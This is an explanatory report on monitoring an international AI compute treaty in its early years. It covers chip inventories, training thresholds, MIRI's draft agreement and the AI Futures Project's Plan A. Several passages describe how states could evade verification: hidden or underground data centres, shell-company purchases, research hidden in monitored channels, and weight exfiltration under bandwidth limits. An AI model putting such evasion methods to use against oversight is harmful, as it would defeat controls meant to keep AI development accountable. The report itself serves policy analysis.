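# Monitoring and verification in the early years of an international compute treaty

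## What a compute treaty would limit, and why its first years are hard to monitor

A compute treaty is a binding agreement between states that limits or monitors the computing power ("compute") used for artificial intelligence (AI). No such treaty exists, though researchers have drafted versions of one. It could cap the number of advanced chips a state may hold, forbid AI projects above a certain size, or only require states to report such chips and projects. All of these options depend on checks, some of which would probably not be ready when the obligations took effect.

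Lawyers call that day the treaty's entry into force. Monitoring becomes mature later, when every check the treaty relies on is in place, has passed its tests and has staff to run it. The time between the two is the interim period, when states have given something up but cannot yet be sure that their rivals have done the same.

### Why chips are the thing to count

An advanced AI system takes data, algorithms, skilled people and chips. Anyone can copy data or an algorithm in seconds and send it across a border unnoticed, but somebody has to make, ship, house and power a chip. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by a panel of independent scientists, bases the case for checking compute on properties of this kind: the most capable systems need large amounts of it, outsiders can detect it, owners can deny it to others, and it can be measured. It is also concentrated.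 One company, TSMC of Taiwan, makes roughly 90 per cent of the world's most advanced AI chips, so inspectors could start from the order books of very few factories.

The chips are specialised to carry out enormous numbers of simple multiplications at once. The H100, which the American firm Nvidia introduced in 2022, has sold for tens of thousands of dollars each. A buyer of 10,000 spends hundreds of millions before paying for a building. To train a large model, the chips must also exchange results constantly, so owners pack them together in data centres. Ten thousand H100s draw about 7 megawatts at full load, before cooling, and nearly all of that power leaves the building as heat. Purchases and power demand on this scale leave traces in customs records and on the electricity grid.

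The same properties let states withhold chips from their rivals. Some already do so through export controls, and the UN scientists acknowledge that this makes compute contested. A treaty would require rivals to count their chips and let each other inspect them while they are still trying to keep chips from each other.

### Units for chips and for training runs

Chips differ in speed, so a limit needs a common unit. A stock of AI chips can be measured in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s that would have the same computing power. One H100 performs at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in AI training. The older A100 is about a third as fast, so 3,000 A100s count as roughly 1,000 H100-equivalents.

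The H100-equivalent, when based on speed alone, does not account for memory. Nvidia's H200 counts as one H100-equivalent because it has the same peak speed as the H100, but it has considerably more memory, which makes it better for some work. This matters because the H200 was the most advanced Nvidia chip that China could buy under US licence in November 2026, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The UN scientists list memory and the links between devices, alongside operations per second, as things a verifier can measure. Drafters would have to choose which of these to count, and each choice would favour somebody's hardware.

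AI projects have a size of their own. Training creates or changes a model; inference runs a finished one, for instance to answer a user's question. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation, and the total for a training run measures how large the run is. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, put the most powerful systems of 2024 at approximately 10²⁵ FLOP. To turn that into chips, suppose that an H100 in a large cluster achieves 40 per cent of its peak, or 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second:

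10²⁵ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10¹⁰ chip-seconds, or about 290,000 chip-days.

Ten thousand H100s would finish such a run in about a month. One thousand would need between nine and ten months.

A training threshold is the number of FLOP above which a treaty requires developers to report a training run, submit it to monitoring, or forgo it. Thresholds become outdated quickly. The UN scientists estimate that the compute used in frontier training has doubled about every six months for a decade. If that growth continued while legislatures debated, a threshold equal to the largest run at the time of signing would be only a sixteenth as large as the largest run two years later.

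### From signature to routine monitoring

Signing a treaty does not yet limit a government's chips. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969), a signatory must only avoid defeating the treaty's purpose while it decides whether to join. To be bound, it must then ratify the treaty. In the United States, ratification requires the approval of two thirds of the senators present; in China, the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress decides. Until both countries have ratified, neither has to give the other a list of its chips or let inspectors into its buildings, unless they agree to apply some provisions early. In the meantime, either country can add to its chip stocks or move them.

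A treaty usually enters into force once an agreed number of states have ratified it, sometimes after a further delay. Its limits then bind the parties, who still lack a verified inventory of compute. A state may have promised to hold no more than a certain number of H100-equivalents while nobody outside it knows how many it has.

The baseline declaration should fill that gap. It is a party's first full statement of the chips it holds and where they are, and it would identify each covered chip cluster, meaning a set of chips large enough that the treaty requires the party to declare it and accept monitoring. At first, the other parties can check the declaration only against their own intelligence, because inspectors have not yet counted the chips. The declaring government may itself be unsure of the total, since companies, universities, ministries and armed forces all buy chips, and some of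 them resell or lease them. The term "undeclared chips" therefore covers chips that a party overlooked as well as chips it hid.

The first inspections require trained people and agreed procedures. The procedures must settle whether an inspector may open a server, photograph a serial number or copy a log file, and who supplies the software that reads the log. The UN scientists describe a "transparency-security tradeoff", in which even basic facts such as a site's location or capacity could give away strategic information, so a host government has reasons to refuse even if it isn't cheating. The problem is most acute in a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to a suspected site at another party's request. Without rules on how long the host may delay and which rooms it may close, such a visit could end in a dispute before inspectors get inside.

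Routine monitoring needs equipment as well as staff. Some of it, such as power meters that detect tampering and devices that record how much data passes between chips, would be installed in existing data centres. More ambitious designs would build the check into the chip. The UN scientists expect such on-chip methods to take a few years to develop and to reach a sufficient share of the world's compute. They advise starting with two simpler techniques, self-reporting and cryptographic audit trails (records that nobody can easily falsify afterwards). The expert estimates they collected for hardware-based checks between states range from two years and tens of millions of dollars to reach production at scale, to "total impossibility". Because these estimates vary so widely, negotiators could not responsibly write a date for mature monitoring into a treaty.

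One stopgap needs no new hardware. Developers would notify their government or an international body before training a highly capable model, and the companies that rent out computing power would confirm the notification before granting access. The UN scientists consider this technically feasible, but it works best where the chips' owner is independent of the developer. In a state programme that runs on the state's own chips, both would answer to the government under suspicion, so the confirmation would be less reliable.

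### What a verifier has to establish

An inspectorate would have to find out whether the declared chips are where the party says they are, whether they do what the party says they do, and whether the party holds a large undeclared stock. Answering one of these questions does little to answer the others, and they become feasible to answer at different times.

Wasil and colleagues sorted ten verification methods by the permission they require, which gives a rough idea of when each could be used. The first group, national technical means, consists of a state's own intelligence tools and needs no consent from the suspected state. It includes satellite images, insiders' reports, energy data, customs records and financial intelligence. The second group, inspections of data centres, chip factories and AI developers, requires access. The third, location tracking and automatic reports from the chips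 themselves, requires rules on how manufacturers design hardware. States already have the first group and could negotiate the second, but would have to wait for much of the third. When Wasil and colleagues wrote, nobody had yet established how well the third group works in practice.

Confirming that declared chips are present is the monitoring task most like ordinary stocktaking. Inspectors count the chips, compare serial numbers with the declaration, and return later to check whether any have moved. Satellite images can show the building and its cooling plant, and the power supply limits how many chips could run inside, but neither gives a count. The weakness of this approach is that someone can truck chips away between visits.

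Checking use is harder, because the same chips can do training and inference. To somebody walking through a data hall, chips training a forbidden model look much like chips answering customers' questions. Wasil and colleagues concede that inspectors could probably detect unauthorised training only if the chips kept logs of their activity. Energy readings help somewhat, because inspectors can convert a fairly accurate figure for the power reaching a site into an approximate number of FLOP. But these estimates are coarse and may catch only large violations. They also cannot distinguish one forbidden run from a hundred permitted ones that add up to the same total. The meters that the UN scientists have in mind have the same limit, since they record power and traffic but not what the chips compute.

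Searching for undeclared chips is a different kind of task, because inspectors have no address to visit. It relies mostly on national technical means, which a state can use even before the treaty takes effect. Wasil and colleagues also describe a way to evade each of these methods. A violator could put a data centre underground and release its heat into a large body of water, or place it inside a power plant, where its electricity use would not stand out. Shell companies can disguise purchases, and a state that makes its own chips or uses older ones leaves little trace in customs data. Wasil and colleagues suggest combining methods so that each covers gaps in the others. This is reasonable, since a hidden site would have to escape satellites, customs analysts and its own disgruntled employees all at once. But nobody can yet say how likely the combination is to fail, because nobody has run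 such a search against a determined opponent hiding AI chips.

Computing capacity rented in other jurisdictions further complicates the count. The UN scientists warn that developers can use it to get around checks that depend on location. In November 2026 the US Commerce Department tightened its restrictions on advanced chips, and AsiaOne reported that the new measures also cover overseas data centres where Chinese entities can rent computing power. A declaration that listed only the chips in a party's own territory would miss those its companies use elsewhere.

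How much this matters depends on breakout time, the time a violator needs to reach a forbidden result after it starts cheating. If a treaty forbade runs of 10²⁵ FLOP, then by the arithmetic above a violator with 1,000 hidden H100-equivalents could complete one in a little over nine months, and a violator with 10,000 could do so in a month. A verifier who can rule out only the larger stock therefore has about nine months to notice the smaller one. Wasil and colleagues want warnings that are both "early" and "reliable", coming before the violator gains a meaningful advantage. Warnings are most likely to come too late during the interim period, when checks are slowest and uncertainty about hidden stocks is greatest.

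### Where diplomacy stood in December 2026

No compute treaty was in force or open for signature in December 2026. The most prominent recent commitment in the United States was a voluntary one involving companies. On 29 September, President Donald Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the Trump administration's preferred term for AI). In it, the companies state their belief that each of them should implement four layers of controls and audits. A former negotiator at the committee that reviews foreign investment in the United States for security risks assessed the accord in Homeland Security Newswire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*. The committee's agreements with companies must by law be effective, verifiable, monitorable and enforceable.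 The former negotiator argues that the accord by itself meets none of these tests, because nothing in it legally compels a signatory to change its behaviour.

The main channel between governments is a dialogue between the United States and China. On 20 September, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an alert system for AI incidents to Chinese officials in New York. The two sides kept export controls on chips out of those talks, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). Within a week, the two countries had agreed to a standing "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which the White House said would meet by November, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026).

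UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (in Chinese) reports that both governments later confirmed 27 November as the date of the next round. It is unconfirmed whether the round took place or whether anyone raised verification at it. Bessent's earlier remarks give little reason to expect that anyone did. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he spoke on 10 November of exchanging best practices for testing advanced models before release, of keeping human judgement in command, and of the alert channel. The topics he named did not include limits on chips or ways of checking them.

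Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that involve AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* noted that no written statement from the talks includes this understanding, and neither government has publicly explained how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. At the Asia-Pacific summit there, Trump also restated his opposition to "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected to the new American chip rules, which Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) dates to 16 November, three days before the meeting. The two presidents were due to meet again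 in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

*A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, a mid-year paper from Asia Society's Center for China Analysis, forecasts that at least one to two years of talks will produce a layered set of technical channels and narrow confidence-building measures rather than a single arms-control treaty. That forecast still looks about right. The paper stresses a bureaucratic obstacle. In both the United States and China, the people who know how to evaluate AI models mostly lack the power to make decisions, while the agencies with that power lack the expertise. An earlier channel between the two countries, opened in Geneva in May 2024, did not survive the change of American administration, and the Center blames its staffing by generalist diplomats. Counting chips requires less of this expertise than evaluating models, but checking what the chips are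 used for requires a good deal of it, and a treaty inspectorate would have to recruit from the same small pool of experts.

### Three views of the interim period

Proposals for a compute treaty differ on what states should do before the checks are ready. Under a draft agreement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit research group in California, states would restrict AI development at once and register the largest chip clusters first. Under another proposal, Plan A, the United States and China would set up a joint regime and improve its checks as it runs. A third approach is for states to test the checks first and accept limits only once they know how well the checks work.

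## The case for restricting at once and registering the largest clusters first

In November 2025, the technical governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published a full treaty text based on this view, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). It proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition to halt progress towards artificial superintelligence, perhaps for decades, while people keep using existing AI systems. It defines superintelligence as AI capable enough to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. An earlier version, MIRI's *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, accompanied a 2025 book that predicts human extinction if anyone builds such a system with present methods. The agreement's provisions for the first two years are worth studying even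 for readers who think that danger is remote and the scheme far too burdensome, because they show in detail what inspectors might do before better equipment exists.

Scher and colleagues argue that waiting is risky because nobody can reliably predict how large a training run must be to produce a dangerous model. Once such a model exists, limiting training is not enough. Inspectors must also police how people use the model, which requires far more intrusive checks.

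Delay also makes chips harder to track, since factories keep shipping them to more buildings in more countries. Scher and colleagues think that states probably do not run large secret data centres yet, but may build some as they come to see what superintelligence would mean for their security. Meanwhile, better algorithms reduce the computing power needed to reach a given level of capability, by a factor of three each year according to the estimate the team uses. A limit of 16 H100-equivalents on unmonitored clusters would have to drop to about five after one year, and to fewer than two after two years, to give the same protection. For this reason the draft also restricts research on algorithms and chips.

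Inspectors can enter a building and count chips now. States could instead wait for chips with built-in reporting mechanisms, but MIRI estimates that mechanisms able to withstand a competent state would take two to five years to develop, and somebody would then have to make new chips or retrofit old ones. A register would also speed up the retrofits, which MIRI thinks might take one to two years if states are already tracking the chips. This part of the argument is hard to fault, because even a government that prefers to rely on mature technology must find its rival's chips before anyone can install it.

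### What the draft would ban

The draft bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. By mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models already exceeded that limit, and anyone can download many of them. MIRI's *Summary* cites an estimate that about 30 models had exceeded ten times the limit by 2025, the first of them OpenAI's GPT-4. For runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, a developer must report the code, the data and the expected size in advance. American and Chinese inspectors must then approve the run in writing at the site, and either side can refuse. Smaller runs need no permission. A separate limit of 10²³ FLOP applies to further training of models that predate the agreement.

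Scher and colleagues set the thresholds low on purpose, to leave a margin for better algorithms, which will make future models of the same size more capable. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in late 2024, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, three times the limit. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* explains the choice further. One reader of the post objected that thresholds should depend on what states can enforce. If superintelligence turned out to need only 10²⁰ FLOP, or about 27 hours on one H100, no inspectorate could realistically police it. The draft's main protection against such a discovery is its restriction on research, which is harder to verify than a count of chips.

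The draft defines a covered chip cluster as any set of AI chips with more computing power or memory than 16 H100s, which have 1,280 gigabytes of memory in total. Chips count as a set if they share a location, work together on a task, or exchange data at more than 25 gigabits a second. The memory rule partly solves the problem of comparing different chips. An H200 has 141 gigabytes, so ten of them form a covered cluster even though they are only as fast as ten H100s.

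Every covered cluster must be at a declared site that inspectors can reach and monitor. The limit is 16 H100s, so three ordinary servers of eight H100s each, in one building, would exceed it. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and MIRI compares such a cluster to the one at a well-funded university laboratory. Hobbyists would rarely own that many, and anyone who trained in secret on 16 H100s would need about two years to complete a training run of the banned size. Scher and colleagues considered lower limits but doubted that authorities could find clusters that small.

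Two bodies would run the agreement. The Executive Council, at first only the United States and China, would decide by consensus. A Coalition Technical Body under it would keep the register and coordinate inspections, and either Council member could veto its decisions.

### From preparation to year 2

Under Appendix D of the draft, authorities deal with the largest clusters first. A cluster of 100,000 H100s could complete a forbidden run within hours and is also the hardest kind to hide. Because most AI chips sit in relatively few large sites, Scher and colleagues expect most chips to be monitored within the first days, even though most clusters would still be unregistered.

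The work starts before the treaty enters into force. By then, domestic authorities should be tracking the location of every cluster above 1,000 H100-equivalents, with most attention to those above 10,000. Intelligence services study the other side's sites by satellite and monitor the black market. Governments train staff and prepare secure buildings for chips that will have to move. Companies can install cameras and other security equipment early, so inspectors only need to check it.

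On day 1, every owner of a covered cluster must report it to the domestic authorities. Domestic and foreign personnel go to the major data centres to stop anyone from removing chips, while aircraft watch for suspicious activity. Monitoring begins at all sites above 10,000 H100-equivalents, most of which keep running where they are. From the same day, any chip that receives a performance or security patch must also have location tracking.

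By day 10, the authorities should have found every cluster above 1,000 H100-equivalents. They use server vendors' records, question people who build and maintain data centres, and inspect suspect buildings. Foreign verifiers check the sales data by conducting their own interviews. They also investigate every site with unusually high power use, including aluminium smelters and desalination plants.

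By day 100, monitoring extends to clusters above 100 H100-equivalents. Owners of clusters below 1,000 move their chips to secure facilities, and international inspectors accompany all major transfers. The owners keep legal ownership of the chips and can use them remotely, just as cloud customers already use chips in data centers. Monitoring does not cover clusters between 16 and 100 until year 2. By then, foreign verifiers have shifted mainly to searching for secret state projects.

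The tools change with cluster size, and the table lists those that Scher and colleagues rate as very useful. "Compensation" means that a government buys chips or pays owners to house them in a monitored site. In a "sting", officials pose as buyers or sellers.

| Cluster size (H100-equivalents) | Registered by | Very useful to domestic authorities | Very useful to foreign verifiers |
|---|---|---|---|
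| 10,000 | Day 1 | Mandatory reports, sales records, inspections, satellite and aerial images, interviews | Mandatory reports, sales records, inspections, satellite and aerial images, power data, black-market monitoring, whistleblowers |
| 1,000 | Day 10 | Mandatory reports, sales records, inspections, interviews | Mandatory reports, sales records, inspections, black-market monitoring, whistleblowers |
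| 100 | Day 100 | Mandatory reports, inspections, compensation, interviews, stings, black-market monitoring | Mandatory reports, sales records, inspections, black-market monitoring, whistleblowers |
| 16 | Year 2 | Mandatory reports, compensation, stings, black-market monitoring | Mandatory reports, sales records, black-market monitoring, whistleblowers |

At 1,000 H100-equivalents, satellite images are only somewhat useful and power data no longer help. At or below this size, foreign verifiers depend heavily on reports that the other government collects and on sales records that it may be able to alter. Their independent evidence comes from smugglers, informants and any buildings they manage to enter. The schedule therefore works better against a careless company than against a government that hides chips in many small batches.

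The treaty text sets a stricter deadline than the appendix. Article V gives each party 120 days to locate, inventory and consolidate all its covered clusters, including the smallest. Under Appendix D, owners are expected to report their clusters by day 100, but the search for unreported ones can run until year 2. A government that met every date in the appendix could therefore be in breach of the treaty from day 121, and its rival would struggle to tell an honest shortfall from concealment. Negotiators could fix this by applying the 120-day deadline only to reports.

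### Switching off chips that inspectors cannot check

A register shows where chips are but not what they are used for. Article VII lists ways to find out, including resident inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, measurements of power, heat and network traffic, and repeat runs of declared work to see whether the results match. During the interim period, if the technical body judges that these methods cannot give "sufficient assurance" about some chips, the owner must power them off. Inspectors or a device approved by the technical body must then keep confirming that the chips stay off.

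It is much easier to confirm that chips are switched off than to confirm that they are being used only as permitted. A power meter cannot distinguish training from inference, but it can show that a hall is idle. Somebody must also guard the building, because a disconnected chip will work again as soon as its owner plugs it in elsewhere.

The cost to owners would be high. At the 2025 price of roughly $31,000 per chip, 10,000 H100s cost about $310 million. If they remain useful for four years, every idle month wastes about $6.5 million of hardware, before any lost revenue or rent. If on-chip checks took three years to arrive, the chips would have lost most of their useful life by then. The country with more chips, currently the United States, would lose more. Customers would also lose the services that ran on the chips. But an owner losing money every day has good reason to help inspectors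 find a method that satisfies them.

The number of chips that would be shut down depends on what counts as sufficient assurance, which the draft leaves to the technical body. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk on the proposal, Aaron Scher acknowledged that it is hard to distinguish benign from dangerous AI activities. A strict standard could close much of the industry in the first week, while under a lenient one the fallback would have little effect. As a middle course, the draft allows the technical body to slow the connections between chips so that they can run existing models but not easily train new ones.

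That course assumes that running existing models is safe. Scher and colleagues judged in August 2025 that models at the time did not obviously seem capable enough to advance superintelligence through inference alone. They also said that a model that could automate much of AI research would require controls on inference too. Negotiators would have to reassess this for the models in use when they signed.

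Military data centres are a harder case. The draft lets sensitive sites give foreign inspectors less access and rely more on automated checks, which are the least developed in the interim period. If the technical body applied the fallback consistently, armed forces would have to switch off many of their AI chips. It is hard to imagine either government accepting this. They might not have to, since each can veto the technical body's decisions and so, on a plain reading, could block an order to power off its own chips. In the earlier web version, MIRI's *Article VII*, an international agency both carried out the inspections and made this judgement.

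### Whether an accused state can block a challenge inspection

Any party may request a visit to a suspected site if it has credible information about dangerous AI activities. The Executive Council must approve the visit by consensus. The host state then has 24 hours to grant access. During that time, others may watch the site and search people and vehicles that leave it. Both the host and the requesting state must accept the inspectors. No party has to receive more than 20 visits a year unless the Council changes the number, again by consensus.

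As drafted, these rules let the United States or China block an inspection on its own territory, because each has a seat on the Council and nothing in the text requires an accused member to abstain. The two Council members can, however, agree to inspect any other party without its consent. The draft models its challenge inspections on the Chemical Weapons Convention, but under that treaty an inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the Executive Council vote within 12 hours to stop it, and neither the accuser nor the accused may vote. Scher and colleagues argue that consensus protects the agreement against short-term pressure to relax its limits. That is a good reason to require consensus for amendments, but requiring it for challenge inspections makes them weakest between the two states that most need them.

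Consensus also gives an accused member more warning, because the member would learn of the request before the Council calls for the inspection and the 24 hours begin. Ten thousand H100s fill about 1,250 servers, too many to move past observers at the gate in a day. But a cluster of three servers fits in a van, and an operator can delete a model or a log file in minutes.

The annual limit of 20 challenge inspections looks tight given the timetable. Foreign verifiers are supposed to have investigated every site with anomalous power use by day 10, and China alone has dozens of aluminium smelters. If each visit to an undeclared site counted as a challenge inspection, verifiers could reach the limit in the second week. They would have to rule out most sites using satellite images and electricity records, or depend on invitations.

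If a state blocked an inspection, other parties could still act. The draft commits the United States and China each to run its own verification effort, based on its intelligence services, and requires the technical body to share everything it learns with both. It also authorises a party with credible evidence of a violation to respond with sanctions and, as a last resort, with sabotage or military strikes. A state might therefore open a suspected site to avoid these responses. But this relies heavily on intelligence at a time when it is least certain, and a wrong inference could lead to an attack on a nuclear-armed state.

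### What the timetable takes for granted

The early dates look achievable mainly because much of the work comes before them. If domestic authorities already know where every cluster above 1,000 H100-equivalents is when the treaty enters into force, they have done most of what the schedule requires of them by day 10. But no treaty would oblige them to locate the clusters before then. Whether foreign verifiers can meet the dates depends on what their intelligence services already know. MIRI thinks these services can probably locate data centres of around 10,000 H100-equivalents, but says it is unclear whether they can locate those of 1,000, for which the appendix allows ten days.

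MIRI's notes also sketch a slower alternative, in which parties would declare and centralise data centres above 100,000 H100-equivalents in the first 10 days and those above 10,000 in the next 30. This would better match the pace at which verifiers can build capacity, but MIRI warns that it might give states more opportunities to hide chips. The same objection applies less strongly to Appendix D, under which owners of small clusters would know months in advance when the search will reach them.

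Domestic law is a harder obstacle. An owner has to report on day 1 only if a statute already requires it and sets a penalty for failing to report. Scher and colleagues cite the American law that implemented the Chemical Weapons Convention as a precedent for binding private companies. Congress passed it in October 1998, almost 18 months after the treaty entered into force. They also suggest that the US government could centralise chips by using its power to take private property for public purposes, which requires it to pay compensation. Owners could contest the amount in court, and perhaps also sue for losses from a forced shutdown.

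The draft gives no figure for staff. Keeping one post filled around the clock takes about five people, allowing for nights, weekends and leave. If one American and one Chinese inspector were always on duty at each of 100 large sites, the two countries would together need about 1,000 trained inspectors on day 1, not counting those needed to look for smaller clusters. Cameras and seals reduce the need for people. Scher and colleagues point to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which watches nuclear sites with more than 1,400 cameras, but that agency has had decades to install them.

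Moving the smaller clusters takes time as well. A party must give 14 days' notice of any transfer of chips and wait for the technical body's approval, which leaves about 105 days of a 120-day deadline for the moves. The receiving sites need enough power, cooling and floor space. Scher and colleagues accept that states may have to build more capacity, but a new data centre usually takes longer than 105 days to build. Chips that arrived before their building was ready would have to be switched off and stored under guard.

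Day 1 is the most credible date in the schedule, provided the preparation has been done, because both sides can already see most of the sites it covers. The dates for clusters below 1,000 H100-equivalents are better read as targets.

### The authors' replies

Scher and colleagues defend the search for existing chips against critics who call it wasted effort because new production will soon far exceed the old stock. They argue that the danger depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips. Ten thousand hidden H100s can train the same model whether they make up a tenth of the world's stock or a thousandth. They also argue that voluntary registration would not help, since each great power would assume that the other was holding chips back. They concede that even compulsory registration may not be enough if a government sabotages the search on its own territory.

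Other critics think the draft is too mild. As long as the chips exist, a state that leaves the agreement could resume training at once, whereas a state without chips or factories might need a decade or more to rebuild. Scher and colleagues accept the shorter breakout time to keep useful AI services running. They are optimistic that strong verification and a willingness to enforce the rules would deter a violator, though both may be weak during the interim period.

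MIRI acknowledges that monitoring states outside the agreement would cost most in the early days, when there are many of them and few members to share the expense. It expects the United States, China and other large economies to pay for it at first. Members would also refuse to sell chips to outsiders, who would struggle to make advanced ones themselves because production depends on a handful of firms.

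Critics' largest objection is that the political will for such an agreement does not exist. Scher and colleagues say the same in their abstract, and they kept that sentence when the paper appeared in conference proceedings in July 2026 (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2026). MIRI replies that people often say this of a policy "right up until it suddenly isn't" true, and that a near miss or a surge of public concern could change minds quickly. It also describes a gradual path for the meantime, beginning with joint declarations and exchanges of information.

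This reply is historically fair, but it fits badly with the timetable. A crisis that produced political will within weeks would leave no time for the mapping, legislation and training that day 1 requires. Scher and colleagues partly anticipate this by listing steps governments could take without a treaty, such as tracking chips, funding trial verification projects and sharing the locations of large data centres. Governments that had not taken those steps beforehand would already have missed the first deadline when the agreement and its bans took effect.

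## The case for a joint US-Chinese regime that improves its checks as it runs

The AI Futures Project, an American nonprofit research group, shares MIRI's fear of superintelligence but would let AI development continue under joint supervision. Its scenario *AI 2027* described an uncontrolled race, and Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that Vice President JD Vance had read it. In July 2026 the group followed it with *AI 2040: Plan A*, a year-by-year story in which the United States and China agree to slow down together. The group presents the story as a recommendation, "what we think should happen, not what will happen". In it, superintelligence would arrive in 2030 without the deal, which delays it to 2040.

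The team had trouble with the interim period even in a written scenario. In an early draft, the two countries agreed to pause before anyone had built most of the technology for checking a pause, so the team added a crash programme for verification earlier in the story. The deal still begins with rough checks. *Total research transparency would be nice*, a sympathetic essay, describes a "crude stopgap deal" that the parties make quickly and then develop into a mature regime.

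### What each side gives up

Scott Alexander, a blogger who wrote a small part of the scenario, sets out the bargain in *Introducing Plan A* (2026). Both governments first take joint control of new chips. They order designers such as Nvidia and Huawei, and manufacturers such as TSMC and its Chinese rival SMIC, to supply only licensed customers, and send inspectors to verify compliance. They also locate all existing chips. Every chip, old or new, then goes to a data centre that the other side may audit.

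The United States would give up its chance of winning the race outright, and its companies would have to show a rival what their chips are doing. China would accept the same exposure and admit American auditors to its chip factories. Both would give up the fastest route to superintelligence. Daniel Kokotajlo, the former OpenAI researcher who leads the group, wants to prohibit sudden leaps driven by AI systems that do AI research, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a summary of an interview with him.

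The team wants a "trustless" agreement, one that a party would have reason to keep even if it expected the other to cheat as much as it could. As Alexander explains it, American leaders in the story have lost control of events but fear that slowing down alone would give China the advantage. Chinese leaders have similar worries and are behind, so an enforced tie would suit them. One reader in the AI Futures Project's online discussion objected that this treats China as a single actor, when a deal that enriched ordinary Chinese people might weaken the small circle around Xi Jinping who would have to sign it. Another participant replied that losing the race would put those leaders in greater danger. That is a reason to sign only if they believe they are in such a race, and the same participant thought that Beijing currently sees AI as just an important economic and military technology.

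The deal is backed by a threat that the AI Futures Project calls "Mutually Assured Compute Destruction". Readers of the scenario describe American chips placed in Mongolia, within range of Chinese bombs, and Chinese chips apparently placed in Canada for the same reason. One reader doubted that Mongolia's small electricity grid could cope. The AI Futures Project replied that AI on this scale needs new power stations anyway, so companies might as well build them there. But power stations take years to build, so in the first years auditors would have to work in many data centres that were not designed for inspection or sited to be exposed to attack.

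### From a six-month halt to supervised growth

The story proceeds year by year, whereas MIRI's draft sets deadlines in days. At the start of 2029 in the story, the world has about 200 million H100-equivalents and uses roughly half of them for AI research and development.

In the *AI 2040 transparency plan*, one of the scenario's supplements, the two countries ban AI research that needs large amounts of computing power for about six months during 2029. Existing models can stay in service, because continued public access to the best AI is a condition of every option in the plan. A declared chip may therefore run an existing model but may not help train a new one. According to the plan, declarations and physical inspections could enforce the ban without giving either government digital access to the other's clusters.

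That is plausible for chips that are switched off but doubtful for chips that are running, because inspectors on foot cannot tell training from inference. Owners of 100 million idle research chips would want to earn money by using them for inference, and inspectors could not confirm how those chips were being used. MIRI's rule that owners switch off whatever inspectors cannot check is more expensive but much easier to apply in these months. The halt would have other costs too. One reader expected the stock market to crash when governments announced it, because investors could not be sure it would end.

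By early 2030 the monitoring infrastructure is in place, and development resumes inside the audited sites. Existing companies still train the models and sell access to them. The two governments set a ceiling on capabilities and raise it for both countries at the same time and rate. They later bring in other states, which follow the rules in return for data centres on their territory, access to the models and a share of the wealth. In the mid-2030s the governments stop raising the ceiling, at about the level of the best human experts. Researchers then use these systems until around 2040 to work out how to make superintelligence safe.

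The team could have proposed extending the halt instead, an option it calls Plan S. It prefers to resume mainly because it expects any deal to break down eventually. Alexander cites New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, which Russia suspended in 2023 and which expired in 2026. He also cites the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, which he says barely lasted two years. If a halt collapsed after 20 years with the safety problems unsolved, the race would resume where it had stopped. The team holds this view tentatively, and one author told a critic that Plan S "might even be better than Plan A".

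### What rivals could see in each other's data centres

From 2030 there are two kinds of data centre. Inference centres run only approved models. Companies may train models or experiment on them only in research centres. Each research centre is a campus that houses several companies' equipment, which the companies continue to own and operate. Auditors and monitoring devices from both governments make sure that every company records what it does.

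These records go into two databases. One holds the models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, along with some training data. No human may look inside it. The other holds the code, the prompts and the models' written reasoning. Anyone in the world may request material from it, and whatever leaves the site also goes into a public archive. Members of the public can also buy computing time on the campus to run their own experiments.

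To keep the weights from leaking, the team would limit all outgoing data to about one megabyte a second and auction the capacity. The limit alone is a weak barrier, because a trillion-parameter model stored at one byte per parameter takes up a terabyte, which could be sent out in under 12 days. The public archive helps more, because a thief would have to disguise the weights as ordinary research traffic that anyone could examine. The team concedes that a cheat could hide research in the monitored channels. One reader pointed to this concession and asked for a numerical bound on how much could pass unnoticed, without which neither government could judge how safe its models were.

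The *AI 2040 transparency plan* compares this arrangement, which the team calls total research transparency, with three alternatives.

| Option | Who sees the research | New algorithms that leak | New training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total research transparency | Everyone | About 67% | Allowed |
| Filtered transparency | Researchers and auditors on site; others get redacted reports | About 47% | Allowed |
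| Algorithmic security | People on site, who may not leave or send information out | About 14% | Allowed |
| Shutdown | Nobody, since large-scale research stops | Not applicable | Forbidden |

The team calls these percentages very rough guesses and admits that its members are not security experts. The percentages matter because the obvious objection to openness is that it helps a hidden project. On these figures, keeping research inside guarded sites would make a difference of only 20 percentage points, because researchers remember what they have learned when they go home. If the true figure for filtered transparency were nearer 20 per cent, the case for openness would be much weaker.

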